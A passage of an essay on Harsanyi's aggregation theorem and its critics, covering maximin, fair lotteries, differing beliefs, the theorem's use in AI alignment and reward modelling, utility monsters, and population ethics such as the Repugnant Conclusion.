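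Applying the rule to people's expected utilities instead repairs this, but the planner is then no longer rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. R now has a minimum of 5 and a product of 25, so it wins under both rules. The planner therefore ranks a coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) above S, even though it ranks each of them below S. No expected-utility maximiser can do this, since the value of a gamble is an average of the values of its results. It also causes a problem in practice, because once the coin lands, the planner will prefer S to the actual result and will want to abandon the plan if it still can.

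The problem arises even if no one chooses to gamble. In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen gives an example in which the only uncertainty is which decision will come up. The AI is equally likely to have to choose between (0, 4) and (1, 1) or between (1, 1) and (4, 0). Under maximin it picks (1, 1) in both cases, so each person's expected utility is 1. Each person's expected utility would be 2 if the AI maximized the sum, because it would then pick the unequal option in both cases.

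The argument is relevant to AI because a system that makes many decisions is in roughly this position. But the example relies on the two people being equally likely to lose. If the first decision has a 90% chance of coming up, person 1's expected utility is only 0.4 under the sum, compared with 1 under maximin. Person 1 then has good reason to object, and the Pareto premise doesn't apply because the two people no longer agree.

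A supporter of maximin can also reject the Pareto principle for gambles. If the planner knew how the coin would land, maximin would favour S whether it was heads or tails, and the planner knows this before the toss. Both people prefer R only because neither knows who will lose. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued along these lines in a 2013 paper that urges planners to decide as they would with full information. Greaves likewise notes that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to doubt the Pareto premise.

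This position is coherent, but its drawback is that before the toss, the planner can't defend S to either person as being in that person's interest, given what anyone knows. After the toss, though, the loser under R has a complaint that nobody would have had under S. Whether to accept the premise depends largely on which of these facts seems more important.

### Diamond's fair lottery

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that the planner must be rational in this sense. Suppose two people need a medicine and there is only one dose. Each would have a utility of 1 with the dose and 0 without it. An impartial planner has no reason to favor either person, so the two outcomes are equally good. The independence condition implies that a coin flip between two equally good outcomes is no better than either of them. The planner should therefore be indifferent between flipping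 a coin and giving the dose to person 1. Diamond thought the coin flip was better, because it gives person 2 a fair chance.

Total utilitarianism permits the coin flip in an exact tie. But if person 1 would benefit slightly more, with a utility of 1.01, maximizing the sum requires giving person 1 the dose for certain. A reader of Mennen's essay raised the same problem with six people and one slice of pie. Rolling a die seems fair, but maximizing the sum requires giving the pie to whoever likes it most.

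One reply is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Getting nothing after a fair draw is arguably a different outcome from getting nothing because the planner picked somebody else. If person 2 minds being passed over without a chance, person 2's utilities will reflect the difference, and a planner who adds up utilities will prefer the coin flip. This works as long as people themselves care about fair treatment. If fairness matters even when nobody minds its absence, the planner will sometimes have a preference where everyone else is indifferent, which violates the Pareto premise. Another problem is that if any difference in how an outcome came about makes it a new outcome, the independence condition no longer rules anything out.

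Diamond's planner thinks a coin flip is better than giving person 1 the dose, so the planner also needs a reason not to flip again after the coin lands in favour of person 1. The natural reason is that person 2 has already had a fair chance, but this makes the history of the decision part of what the planner values, which is what the reply above recommends.

Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi against other critics but treat Diamond's objection as a serious way to avoid the conclusion. In practice, the disagreement is about how much total utility to give up for a fair procedure. In the example with utilities of 1.01 and 1, flipping the coin lowers expected total utility by only 0.005, and many people would gladly accept that loss. They would hesitate to flip it if one patient would die without the dose and the other would have a headache.

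### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that the theorem had much to do with utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians wanted to add up how well off people are, but Harsanyi's numbers represent how people choose between gambles. Sen complained that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" for the planner to add.

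Suppose the original numbers for the three policies, such as (10, 9, 1) for policy A, measure how well off each person is. Suppose also that everyone is cautious and ranks gambles by the expected square root of their own welfare. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem are then the square roots. With equal weights, Harsanyi's planner chooses B, while a planner who maximised total welfare would choose A. In this case, Harsanyi's planner gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, as many critics of utilitarianism want.

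John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Harsanyi's premises concern only preferences, and we can represent the same preferences with other numbers. If we replace each person's utility u with e raised to the power u, a planner who ranked outcomes by adding the old numbers gets the same ranking by multiplying the new ones. Whether we describe the planner as adding therefore depends on a convention about how to write utilities down.

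Harsanyi replied that a planner who always maximises a sum of these utilities is a utilitarian, and that refusing to call the utilities welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was largely right anyway. According to Greaves, early utilitarians who used words like "happiness" and "well-being" had a fairly clear idea of which outcomes were better for a person, but probably no precise idea of what would make one improvement twice as large as another. If so, there was never a definite quantity that Harsanyi's utilities could fail to match. Harsanyi proposed a way to make the idea precise and showed that, on that reading, the utilitarian formula follows. Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", though the claim about what the early utilitarians meant is tentative.

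Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen differently. They start with a classical utilitarian who already has a measure of welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. Under some technical conditions, chiefly that each person's welfare can vary independently of everyone else's, they prove that the measure of welfare must match the utilities inferred from people's choices between gambles, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Any other planner who satisfies the premises must therefore maximise a weighted sum of welfare.

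Suppose again that people rank gambles by the expected square root of their welfare. Everyone would then rather have 40 for certain than a coin flip between 100 and 0, since the square root of 40 is 6.3 and the square roots of 100 and 0 average 5. A planner who maximises expected total welfare prefers the flip, which averages 50 each, and so goes against what everyone wants. Ranking gambles by the expected square root of total welfare would fix this if one coin flip gave everyone 100 or everyone 0, but it can fail if the flip affects only one person. Suppose ten others have 100 each whatever happens. Giving the one person a certain 40 makes the total 1,040, which has a square root of 32.25. The flip makes the total either 1,100 or 1,000, and the square roots of those average 32.39, so the planner still prefers the flip. The person concerned prefers the certain 40 and nobody else is affected,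 so the planner violates the Pareto premise. A utilitarian in this situation has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises or measure welfare by how people choose between gambles.

This is a good answer to the charge that the theorem is irrelevant to utilitarianism, but it doesn't help someone who isn't already a utilitarian, or who would rather give up a premise than change how they measure welfare. The choice of measure also seems more than verbal, because it can change who gets help. Suppose two people each have half a day of help from an assistant, and one more half-day is available. Set the utility of no help at 0 and of a full day at 1 for both. A cautious person might be indifferent between half a day for certain and a 70% chance of a full day (and otherwise none), so half a day is worth 0.7 to them. It is worth 0.5 to a person who is neutral about risk. The extra half-day then adds 0.3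 for the cautious person and 0.5 for the other, so maximizing the sum means giving it to the person who minds risk less. That might be right, but defining welfare this way isn't enough to justify it.

The example of policies S and R avoids this difficulty because it depends only on both people preferring R, which is true whatever the numbers measure.

### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch and Russell show that a fixed weighted sum can fail when people disagree about them. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

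If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. They could instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then believes they have a 90% chance of getting 30, an expected utility of 27, so both prefer this to sharing.

No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can carry it out. Once the robot sees the cake, the colour makes no difference to anyone's utility. If Alice or Bob has more than two thirds of the weight, the robot gives that person the whole cake whatever its colour. If both have less than two thirds, it splits the cake. If one has exactly two thirds, the robot is indifferent between these options, but however it breaks the tie, the other can expect no more than 20.

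To satisfy the Pareto principle, the robot has to judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs and change the weights as it learns. Critch and Russell prove that it must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes the ratio to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and she gets the whole cake. After two independent observations that each favour Alice's beliefs by 9 to 1, her weight is 81 times Bob's. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, their relative weights would never change, and the result would be Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

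The mathematics is sound, but the cake example also gives a reason to doubt the Pareto principle when beliefs differ. Whoever wins the bet gets the whole cake and a utility of 30, so the bet produces a total of 30 whatever the colour turns out to be, while sharing produces 40. Alice and Bob both favour the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that a planner should defer to people's tastes but need not defer to their factual beliefs. When a reader raised the problem of differing beliefs, Mennen made a similar argument that a very capable AI could estimate the probabilities better than anyone else, and could give people what they would want if they knew what it knew. The planner then judges everyone's prospects by one set of probabilities, and fixed weights are enough.

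Critch and Russell address a different problem, which is how to get companies or countries to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. Each party will decide whether to join based on its own beliefs, even if they are mistaken, and an offer of 27 is more attractive than an offer of 20. Shifting weights therefore make more sense as terms for a contract than as an account of what is best for the people involved. Even as a contract, the arrangement depends on the losing party sticking to it after its predictions have failed and its influence has shrunk. The theorem also requires the parties to know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and Critch and Russell leave open how the parties would reach that point.

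### Appeals to the theorem in AI alignment

Mennen's essay applies Harsanyi's theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. Mennen argues that such an AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, because otherwise it might make a choice that everyone opposes. In Mennen's view, equality is good only because people are averse to risk, which their utilities already reflect, so adding a separate term for equality would count it twice.

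In reply to the essay, one reader pointed out that no one has to accept a theorem's conclusion, since they can reject a premise instead. Others doubted that real people have preferences consistent enough to satisfy the first premise. Mennen answered that an AI would have to treat people as having consistent preferences underneath their inconsistent choices. Another reader suggested that working out what people would want on reflection might produce consistent preferences.

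Another exchange concerned people who have to be persuaded to cooperate. Suppose one agent gets a utility of 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if 90% becomes staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither of them worse off than fighting has to prefer a lottery between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain. Harsanyi's planner can't have that preference, for the same reason it can't share Diamond's. It prefers one agent's outcome if the weights are unequal, and if they are equal, it is indifferent between either outcome and an even lottery.

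One participant suggested flipping a coin before building the AI to decide which agent's goals it will have. Each side then gets an even chance, and the resulting AI is perfectly rational. The objection was that the agents would have found the fair solution themselves, and the AI's own preferences wouldn't reflect it. Mennen was willing to let some people end up worse off, provided they couldn't have predicted it. But people who studied the AI's design and learned they would lose would have a reason to shut the project down. If an AI project needs broad consent, this is a serious problem for using Harsanyi's argument, which doesn't account for what people could get by refusing to cooperate.

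The replies also show how much the result depends on the weights. One worry was a "utility monster", someone who gets so much more out of resources than other people that maximizing the sum gives them everything. Mennen's answer was to multiply that person's utilities by a small number, which solves the problem, but the theorem doesn't determine the number. Mennen also described an egoist, who cares only about their own happiness, and an altruist, who cares equally about both people's. Adding up their utility functions counts the egoist's happiness three times as much as the altruist's, because the altruist's preferences support it too. The theorem also assumes a fixed population. If an AI instead counted whoever was alive at the time, people would have an incentive to create others who share their values, or to kill those who don't.

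Technical papers cite the theorem more briefly. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) propose a method for training reward models to target the population's average utility when annotators disagree. They justify that target with Harsanyi's theorem and an added condition that the planner treats users symmetrically. They concede in a footnote that their utilities are defined over outcomes that are certain, not over gambles.

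That concession weakens the justification considerably. Aouad and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each person, so the size of a utility gap depends on how consistently that person chooses. Harsanyi's utilities reflect the risks a person would take to get one outcome instead of another. These two measures can easily differ. Someone might choose the better-spelled of two replies almost every time while caring very little about spelling. The same person might choose inconsistently between two pieces of medical advice because it is hard to tell which is right, even though a great deal depends on the choice. A sum based on consistency would give more weight to the spelling. To rely on Harsanyi's argument, researchers would have to ask people about gambles or show that the two scales agree.

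In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums of utilities. They leave the weights open, which is closer to what Harsanyi proved. But they require the weights to be non-negative, which the condition they cite, Pareto indifference, doesn't guarantee. Their model also infers utilities from how reliably people choose, so these too may not represent people's preferences over gambles, as the theorem requires.

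Wojtowicz and colleagues then design systems that maximise the sum within limits on how much any person or group may lose. Harsanyi's theorem can't support such limits, though they may be a good idea. Suppose the limit is that nobody's expected utility may fall below 4. The outcomes (9, 1) and (1, 9) both break it, but a coin flip between them is acceptable because it gives each person an expected utility of 5. A planner who ranks options this way violates the independence condition, just as Diamond's does. Developers who want such limits need another reason, such as a belief that people have rights against serious harm, or doubts about how accurately anyone can measure the utilities in the sum.

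## What maximising the total implies for a fixed group of people

Total utilitarianism ranks policies by the sum of everyone's utilities, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. This has several uncomfortable implications even for a fixed group. Developers who want to limit how much anyone can lose are worried because the sum sets no such limit.

### What follows from the formula

The total does not depend on who has the utility. Policy A gives the three people utilities of (10, 9, 1), which total 20, so by this measure a policy that gives them (20, 0, 0) is equally good and one that gives them (21, 0, 0) is better. Taking person 3's only point and giving it to person 1, who already has ten, leaves the total unchanged.

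Small gains to many people can also outweigh a loss of any size to a few. Suppose a change takes 1,000 points from one person and gives everyone else a hundredth of a point. It raises the total if more than 100,000 people gain. In a system with a hundred million users, the total would rise even if the change took 1,000 points from each of 999 people and gave everyone else the same hundredth of a point.

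Maximising total utility gives resources to whoever gets the most utility out of them. Suppose two people share 100 hours of an assistant's time, and x hours give the first person a utility of 2√x and the second √x. The total is greatest when one more hour would add the same utility for either person, which happens when the first has 80 hours and the second has 20. Their utilities are then 17.9 and 4.5, compared with 14.1 and 7.1 if they split the time equally. If the second person gets less out of each hour because of a disability, maximising the total adds to that disadvantage by also giving them less time.

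Utilitarians reply that maximising the sum usually favours equality in practice, because extra resources do less good for people who already have plenty. If utility is the square root of income, moving $100 from someone with $10,000 to someone with $100 lowers the first person's utility by 0.5 and raises the second's by 4.1. Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (2019) describes this as the standard economic argument for redistribution, before economists consider how taxes affect incentives to work. But the argument assumes that people get similar benefits from the same income, and it gives no reason to prefer equal utilities when they don't.

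Another reply is that examples like (20, 0, 0) look worse than they are because we read the numbers as if they were money. A second $10,000 does a person less good than the first, so giving one person everything is wasteful. But utilities already account for this, so going from 10 to 20 is by definition as large an improvement as going from 0 to 10. This is a good reason to distrust a first reaction to a table of numbers, but it has less force when an example describes people's situations in ordinary words, because there are no numbers to misread.

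### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) introduced the utility monster, who gets far more utility from resources than anyone else. Nozick writes that utilitarianism seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw" (quoted in Conversable Economist). Diminishing returns only partly prevent this. If a hundred ordinary people each get √x units of utility from x units of resources and the monster gets 10√x, maximising total utility gives the monster half of the resources. If the monster gets 100√x, its share is 99%.

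Harsanyi's account of how we compare utilities implies that no human being is like this. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he argues that once we allow for differences in taste, education, health and so on, we should assume that other people have much the same capacity for satisfaction as we do. He accepts that no observation could confirm this, but points out that we make the same kind of assumption when we believe that other people are conscious. This seems reasonable for humans, though it offers little guidance about beings very different from us.

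Whether a utility monster can exist also depends on how we put people's utilities on a common scale. Range normalisation rules out utility monsters because it makes everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, so nobody can gain more than one point from any decision.

A scale that reduces the monster's claim also reduces the claim of a patient in severe pain, who gets far more from a dose of painkiller than anyone else would. Most people would give the dose to the patient and refuse the monster, presumably because the patient is badly off and the monster isn't. The sum doesn't reflect that difference, because it depends only on the size of each gain. Changing the scale therefore doesn't answer the objection for anyone who thinks that how well off people already are should matter.

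### The separateness of persons

John Rawls traced the problem to treating a society as if it were one person. It makes sense to put up with an unpleasant visit to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the person who suffers also gets the benefit. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism extends this way of choosing to everybody at once, and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Someone who loses so that others can gain may get nothing in return, and, as Nozick put it, "his is the only life he has".

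*The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) replies that the people who would benefit also have only one life. Anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts that a benefit to one person can justify a loss to another. Rawls's own theory often requires the wealthy to make sacrifices without compensation. So a lack of compensation doesn't by itself show that a policy is wrong, although it could still be a reason to give losses extra weight.

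Chappell and Meissner also say that many arguments for utilitarianism don't treat society as one big person. Harsanyi's theorem comes closer to treating it that way than most, because its second premise, the one Diamond objected to, requires the planner to choose between gambles just as a rational individual would. A utilitarian who relies on the theorem therefore has to answer Rawls's objection.

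A related complaint is that maximising the total makes people replaceable. Suppose Connie has enough antivenom to save only one of two poisoned people, and the total is the same either way. It would be disturbing if she felt as indifferent as she would between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell answers that a utilitarian can value each person separately. Connie should feel torn and regret the death of the person she can't save, just as an art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still mourn the one. This is a plausible account of how a utilitarian should feel, but it doesn't change any decision, and people who object to policy A on behalf of person 3 want a different policy.

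### One person's agony and many people's pleasure

In T. M. Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. To save him from an hour of severe pain, the station would have to interrupt a football match that a great many people are enjoying. If the pain would lower Jones's utility a million times as much as the interruption would lower each viewer's, maximising total utility means leaving him in pain whenever there are more than a million viewers, although to most people the number of viewers seems irrelevant.

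Scanlon's theory, contractualism, explains why. It rules out principles that people could reasonably reject, given the reasons each individual has. Jones has a much stronger reason to reject a principle that leaves him in agony than any one viewer has to reject a principle that interrupts the match, and the viewers can't combine their complaints. But Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's remark that the part of his book about aggregation was the part that seemed to him "least satisfactory". Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, still defends the idea that we should be able to justify our actions to others, but admits that his formulation of it has "some serious problems". Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many of the principles contractualists have proposed for harm and rescue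 seem to amount to aggregation under another name.

Refusing to add up benefits also has strange results. Chappell and Meissner compare giving one adult fifty more years of life with giving a million children with cancer five more years each. The adult has the largest individual claim, but helping the children is clearly better. Derek Parfit suggested that Jones should come first because he is so much worse off than the viewers. This is compatible with adding up benefits as long as gains to the worse off count for more. But if the extra weight is finite, enough viewers would still outweigh Jones.

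Parfit also attacked the idea that tiny benefits never add up to anything important. Suppose we think it is better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of others an extra minute each. If we made this choice once for each person in a community of 1,051,201 people, everyone would gain a year. If we had chosen the minutes every time, each person would have gained 1,051,200 minutes, or two years, so always favouring the larger individual benefit leaves everyone a year worse off.

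This is a strong argument against using such a principle as a standing policy, including in an AI system that makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, but a weaker one against using it for a single choice. In Parfit's community, everyone who gives up a year gets two years back, so nobody loses overall, whereas Jones gets nothing back. Chappell and Meissner respond that the value of one choice doesn't depend on whether others follow it, but someone who cares about compensation would disagree.

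They also suggest that our intuitions about Jones are unreliable because people barely react to the difference between a million and a billion. Some suspicion is fair, since people do this even where numbers obviously matter. But we would expect people who think the size of the audience is irrelevant to react the same way to both numbers, so their reaction doesn't show that they have made a mistake.

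### Malice and envy

The sum counts every preference, including preferences for other people to do badly. Bernard Williams described a majority so prejudiced that they find the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. Suppose expelling a minority of ten people would lower each of their scores by 1,000 points and raise everyone else's by one point. If the majority has more than 10,000 people, expelling the minority raises the total.

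In reply to a similar example, R. M. Hare said that no actual Nazis had desires strong enough to outweigh the suffering they caused. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that the desires need not be strong if enough people have them. Chang adds that the problem can arise in less extreme cases, for instance if hostility to foreigners tips the balance in favour of an immigration restriction.

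Harsanyi would leave sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum. In his view, utilitarian duties come from goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. This exclusion is attractive but hard to reconcile with his view that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them. He corrects for mistakes by using the preferences people would have if they were well informed and reasoned carefully, but some people might still be malicious under those conditions. He acknowledges that nobody has offered a clear criterion for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones.

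Leaving out envy can also violate the Pareto principle. Suppose two neighbours each mind the other's income twice as much as they value their own. Each has a utility of 5 − 10 = −5 if both incomes are 5, and 6 − 12 = −6 if both are 6. They both prefer the lower incomes, but a planner who ignores envy chooses the higher ones. Harsanyi's theorem still holds if its premises apply only to the preferences left after envy is excluded. But its main attraction was that it prevented a planner from imposing something everyone opposes, and this planner imposes incomes that both neighbours oppose.

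Chang proposes to ignore objectionable preferences only when people disagree, so that unanimous preferences always win. The neighbours would then get the lower incomes. Chang accepts that this rule breaks some conditions social choice theorists usually impose, which he considers too strict.

### Altruists

Ronald Dworkin would go further and exclude every preference about what other people get, including kind ones. He argued that counting them is a form of double counting, because a person's chances then depend partly on how much others like them. H. L. A. Hart thought leaving them out was undercounting, since it ignores some of what people want. Chang sides with Dworkin on much of this but notes that counting them looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that these preferences shouldn't count.

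Altruists might want their preferences about other people left out of the total. Mennen's altruist lost influence to an egoist, and the same thing happens when two people care about each other unequally. For example, Ana's utility might be her own benefit plus half of Ben's utility, while Ben's is his own benefit plus a fifth of Ana's utility. Solving the two equations shows that a benefit of 1 to Ana raises the total by 1.33, and the same benefit to Ben raises it by 1.67. An assistant that maximises the total will therefore help Ben unless Ana would benefit at least 25% more. Ana is at a disadvantage because she cares more about Ben than he does about her, so she could get more help by caring less about him or pretending to.

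Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the sum. If the aim is to satisfy preferences, Ana has little to complain about, since helping Ben gives her part of what she wants. If the sum is meant to be a fair agreement between people, it seems wrong to penalise her for being generous. Counting only personal benefits would treat Ana and Ben equally.

Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), concluded, like Dworkin, that the social sum should exclude all preferences about others. Yet he also insists there that altruism is genuine, citing parents who make great sacrifices for their children. Suppose a parent and child must choose between a benefit of 3 for the parent and a benefit of 2 for the child. If the parent cares twice as much about the child's benefit as about their own, and the child cares only about its own, both prefer the benefit for the child. A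 planner who counts only personal benefits chooses the one for the parent, by 3 to 2. Excluding altruistic preferences can therefore violate the Pareto principle too.

### One machine and many people

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which they would learn from people's behaviour. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he treats how such a machine should act for more than one person as an open research problem. The difficulties he lists include evil people's preferences, comparisons between people, and the desire to have more than others. *Provably Beneficial AI*, also by Russell, mentions utility monsters too and recommends giving no weight to sadism, pride and envy.

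A machine that learns from behaviour might struggle to follow that advice. In Dworkin's example, a white law school applicant favours excluding black students. The applicant might feel contempt for them or might want less competition, and a vote for exclusion would look the same in both cases. Even if the machine could identify and ignore the contempt, the applicant's gain from having fewer competitors would still count.

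Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) describes a household robot that tells its hungry owner to make her own dinner, because people in Somalia need its help more urgently, and then leaves. If an hour of the robot's time is worth 1 point to the owner and 50 to someone who is starving, a robot that maximises the total would leave, and would stay away as long as anyone elsewhere would benefit more. Russell worries that nobody would buy such a robot, so it would help no one. He suggests that it would need some loyalty to its owner.

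A utilitarian can defend some loyalty while still maximising the total. Harsanyi argues that we should choose the general rule with the best results instead of judging each act separately. Breaking a promise might sometimes do slightly more good than keeping it, but promises would lose much of their value if everyone knew that people would break them in such cases. Similarly, a rule that robots normally stay with their owners could produce a greater total if people wouldn't buy robots without it. But this justifies only as much loyalty as buyers require. If owners would accept their robots leaving for a month each year, maximising the total would require the robots to go.

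Comparing people's claims one at a time wouldn't keep the robot at home either, since a starving person has a stronger claim than someone who wants dinner. Scanlon quotes Elizabeth Ashford's conclusion that his theory leads to an "exceedingly demanding principle of aid". A weighted sum would keep the robot at home if it counted the owner more than fifty times as much as a stranger, and Harsanyi's theorem permits those weights. But people who can afford a robot would then count for more than people who can't.

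## Total and average welfare when the number of people can change

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, but many decisions affect how many people there will be. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of software that allocates doctors' time, laboratory tests and money in a health service. The software's choices trade off people's life span, quality of life and fertility. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped much of present-day population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes.

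### Three rules and the zero they need

The table shows the results of applying the total, average and critical-level rules to two populations of very different sizes. The critical level, which is subtracted from each person's welfare, is 5.

| Population | Total | Average | Critical-level total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 80 | 800 billion | **80** | **750 billion** |
| 1 trillion people at 1 | **1,000 billion** | 1 | −4,000 billion |

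The position of zero on the welfare scale affects how the total rule ranks outcomes when the number of people can change, though not when the group is fixed. If we lowered every welfare level in the table by 1, the trillion people would have a total welfare of zero and the ten billion would still have 790 billion, so the total rule would favour the smaller population. The numbers therefore have to measure how good a whole life is for the person living it, and zero has to mean a neutral life. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, defines a neutral life as one with the same welfare as a life that contains nothing good or bad. We can't work out where that point is from preferences between gambles.

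### The faults of each rule

In cases like this, the total rule leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are "barely worth living". Arrhenius, paraphrasing Parfit, imagines lives of assembly-line work, potatoes and piped background music.

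The average rule avoids this conclusion but has a worse problem. If 1,000 people each have a welfare of 80 and we add one person at −100, whose life is terrible, the average falls to 79.8. If we instead add 1,000 people at 70, all with very good lives, it falls to 75. Under the average rule, adding the person who suffers is therefore better. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. If everyone is at −100, adding people at −90 even counts as an improvement under the average rule.

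Average welfare also depends on people whom the decision doesn't affect. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) repeats Parfit's objection that whether we should have children can't depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

Critical-level rules have their own version of the Sadistic Conclusion. With the critical level at 5, adding one person at −100 lowers the score by 105, while adding 1,000 people at 4 lowers it by 1,000, so the rule ranks the first addition higher. It also ranks a million tormented people at −100 above a trillion people at 1, with scores of −105 million and −4 trillion. The score can also be lower for a population that is both larger and better off. A thousand people at 1 score −4,000, but five thousand people at 3 score −10,000.

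Compromises between the total and the average haven't done better. Yew-Kwang Ng described a rule that multiplies average welfare by a factor that grows by less with each added person. In Arrhenius's example, the first person adds 1 to the factor, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81. If one person has a welfare of 100, adding two people at 1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so the rule ranks adding one unhappy person above adding two people with positive welfare. Theodore Sider's rule gives the happiest person full weight and each less happy person a smaller weight. If each weight is half the previous one, two people at 10 score 15, but a pair at 12 and 7 scores 15.5, even though their total welfare is lower and less equally shared. Sider rejected the rule because of how it treats inequality.

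### Why no rule satisfies everyone's intuitions

Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that these failures are not bad luck. The simplest, which Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, proves in three steps, uses four conditions:

- **Quality:** there is some population, with everyone at the same very high level of welfare, that is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.
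- **Dominance addition:** if we make everyone in a population better off and also add people whose lives are worth living, the result is at least as good as before.
- **Inequality aversion:** if some people are well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for them all to be at any chosen level in between.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size and neither contains any inequality, the one with higher welfare is better.

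The next table adapts an example of Huemer's to the steps of the proof.

| Population | Members | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| L | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| M | 100 million at 2 | 200 million | 2 |
| N | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

L is at least as good as K by dominance addition, since the original million gain a point each and the newcomers have lives worth living. M is at least as good as L by inequality aversion. (If 99 million badly-off people aren't enough for that condition, we can use a larger number.) N is better than M by egalitarian dominance. If the ranking is transitive, N is therefore better than K. But under the quality condition, some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population like N, and the same argument applies if we start with that population instead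 of K. So no transitive ranking meets all four conditions.

The total rule violates the quality condition. The average rule violates dominance addition, because the average falls from 100 to 2 between K and L. The critical-level rule also violates dominance addition, because K scores 95 million and L scores −300 million. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, would give up transitivity instead. Huemer objects that someone who prefers K to N, N to L and L to K would pay a little for each trade and could end up back where they started with less money.

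### The case for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Huemer thinks the conditions leading to N are far more secure than the intuition against it. Everyone who would exist in either K or L has a self-interested reason to prefer L. The original million are better off in L, and the other 99 million would rather have a life worth living than none. Even if we count only the people who exist in both populations, L is better for all of them.

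He also gives reasons to distrust the intuition. When we compare the two populations, we tend to imagine living in each, which ignores their sizes. We also have a poor grasp of large numbers, which Chappell and Meissner blamed for the intuition about Jones and which affects this comparison too. We underestimate how much small amounts add up to. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick. Finally, it is hard to imagine a life that is only slightly good without picturing a bad one.

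These points make the intuition weaker evidence, but the argument from K to N is also less secure than Huemer suggests. In the step from L to M, a million people fall from 101 to 2 so that 99 million others can rise from 1 to 2. Someone who would save Jones from an hour of agony no matter how many viewers miss the football may well refuse that exchange. Thomas notes that inequality aversion is more plausible if we can get from an excellent life to a poor one in a finite number of small steps. Inequality aversion can fail if some losses are different in kind from small gains, so that no number of those gains makes up for them.

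Rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion also achieves less than it seems to. *Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson, 2021) proves that any plausible ranking implies some version of it once we allow for people whom the decision doesn't affect. This includes the average rule. If 100 trillion other people have neutral lives, adding ten billion people at 80 raises the average to 0.008, but adding a trillion people at 1 raises it to 0.0099, so the rule prefers adding the trillion.

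In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 other philosophers and economists agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They did not all endorse the conclusion or the total rule. They also report that Parfit, late in his career, decided it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments just because their conclusions seemed implausible.

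Supporters of the total rule must also accept what Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For example, the rule ranks a billion people at −100 and a trillion at 1 above ten billion people at 80, because the first population's total welfare is 900 billion and the second's is 800 billion. People who give extra weight to suffering can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reject this one. But Arrhenius also offered a theorem to show that ruling out a conclusion closely related to the Very Repugnant Conclusion conflicts with other attractive conditions. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and proved a slightly weaker result, which he considers about as troubling.

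### Living every life, or one life at random

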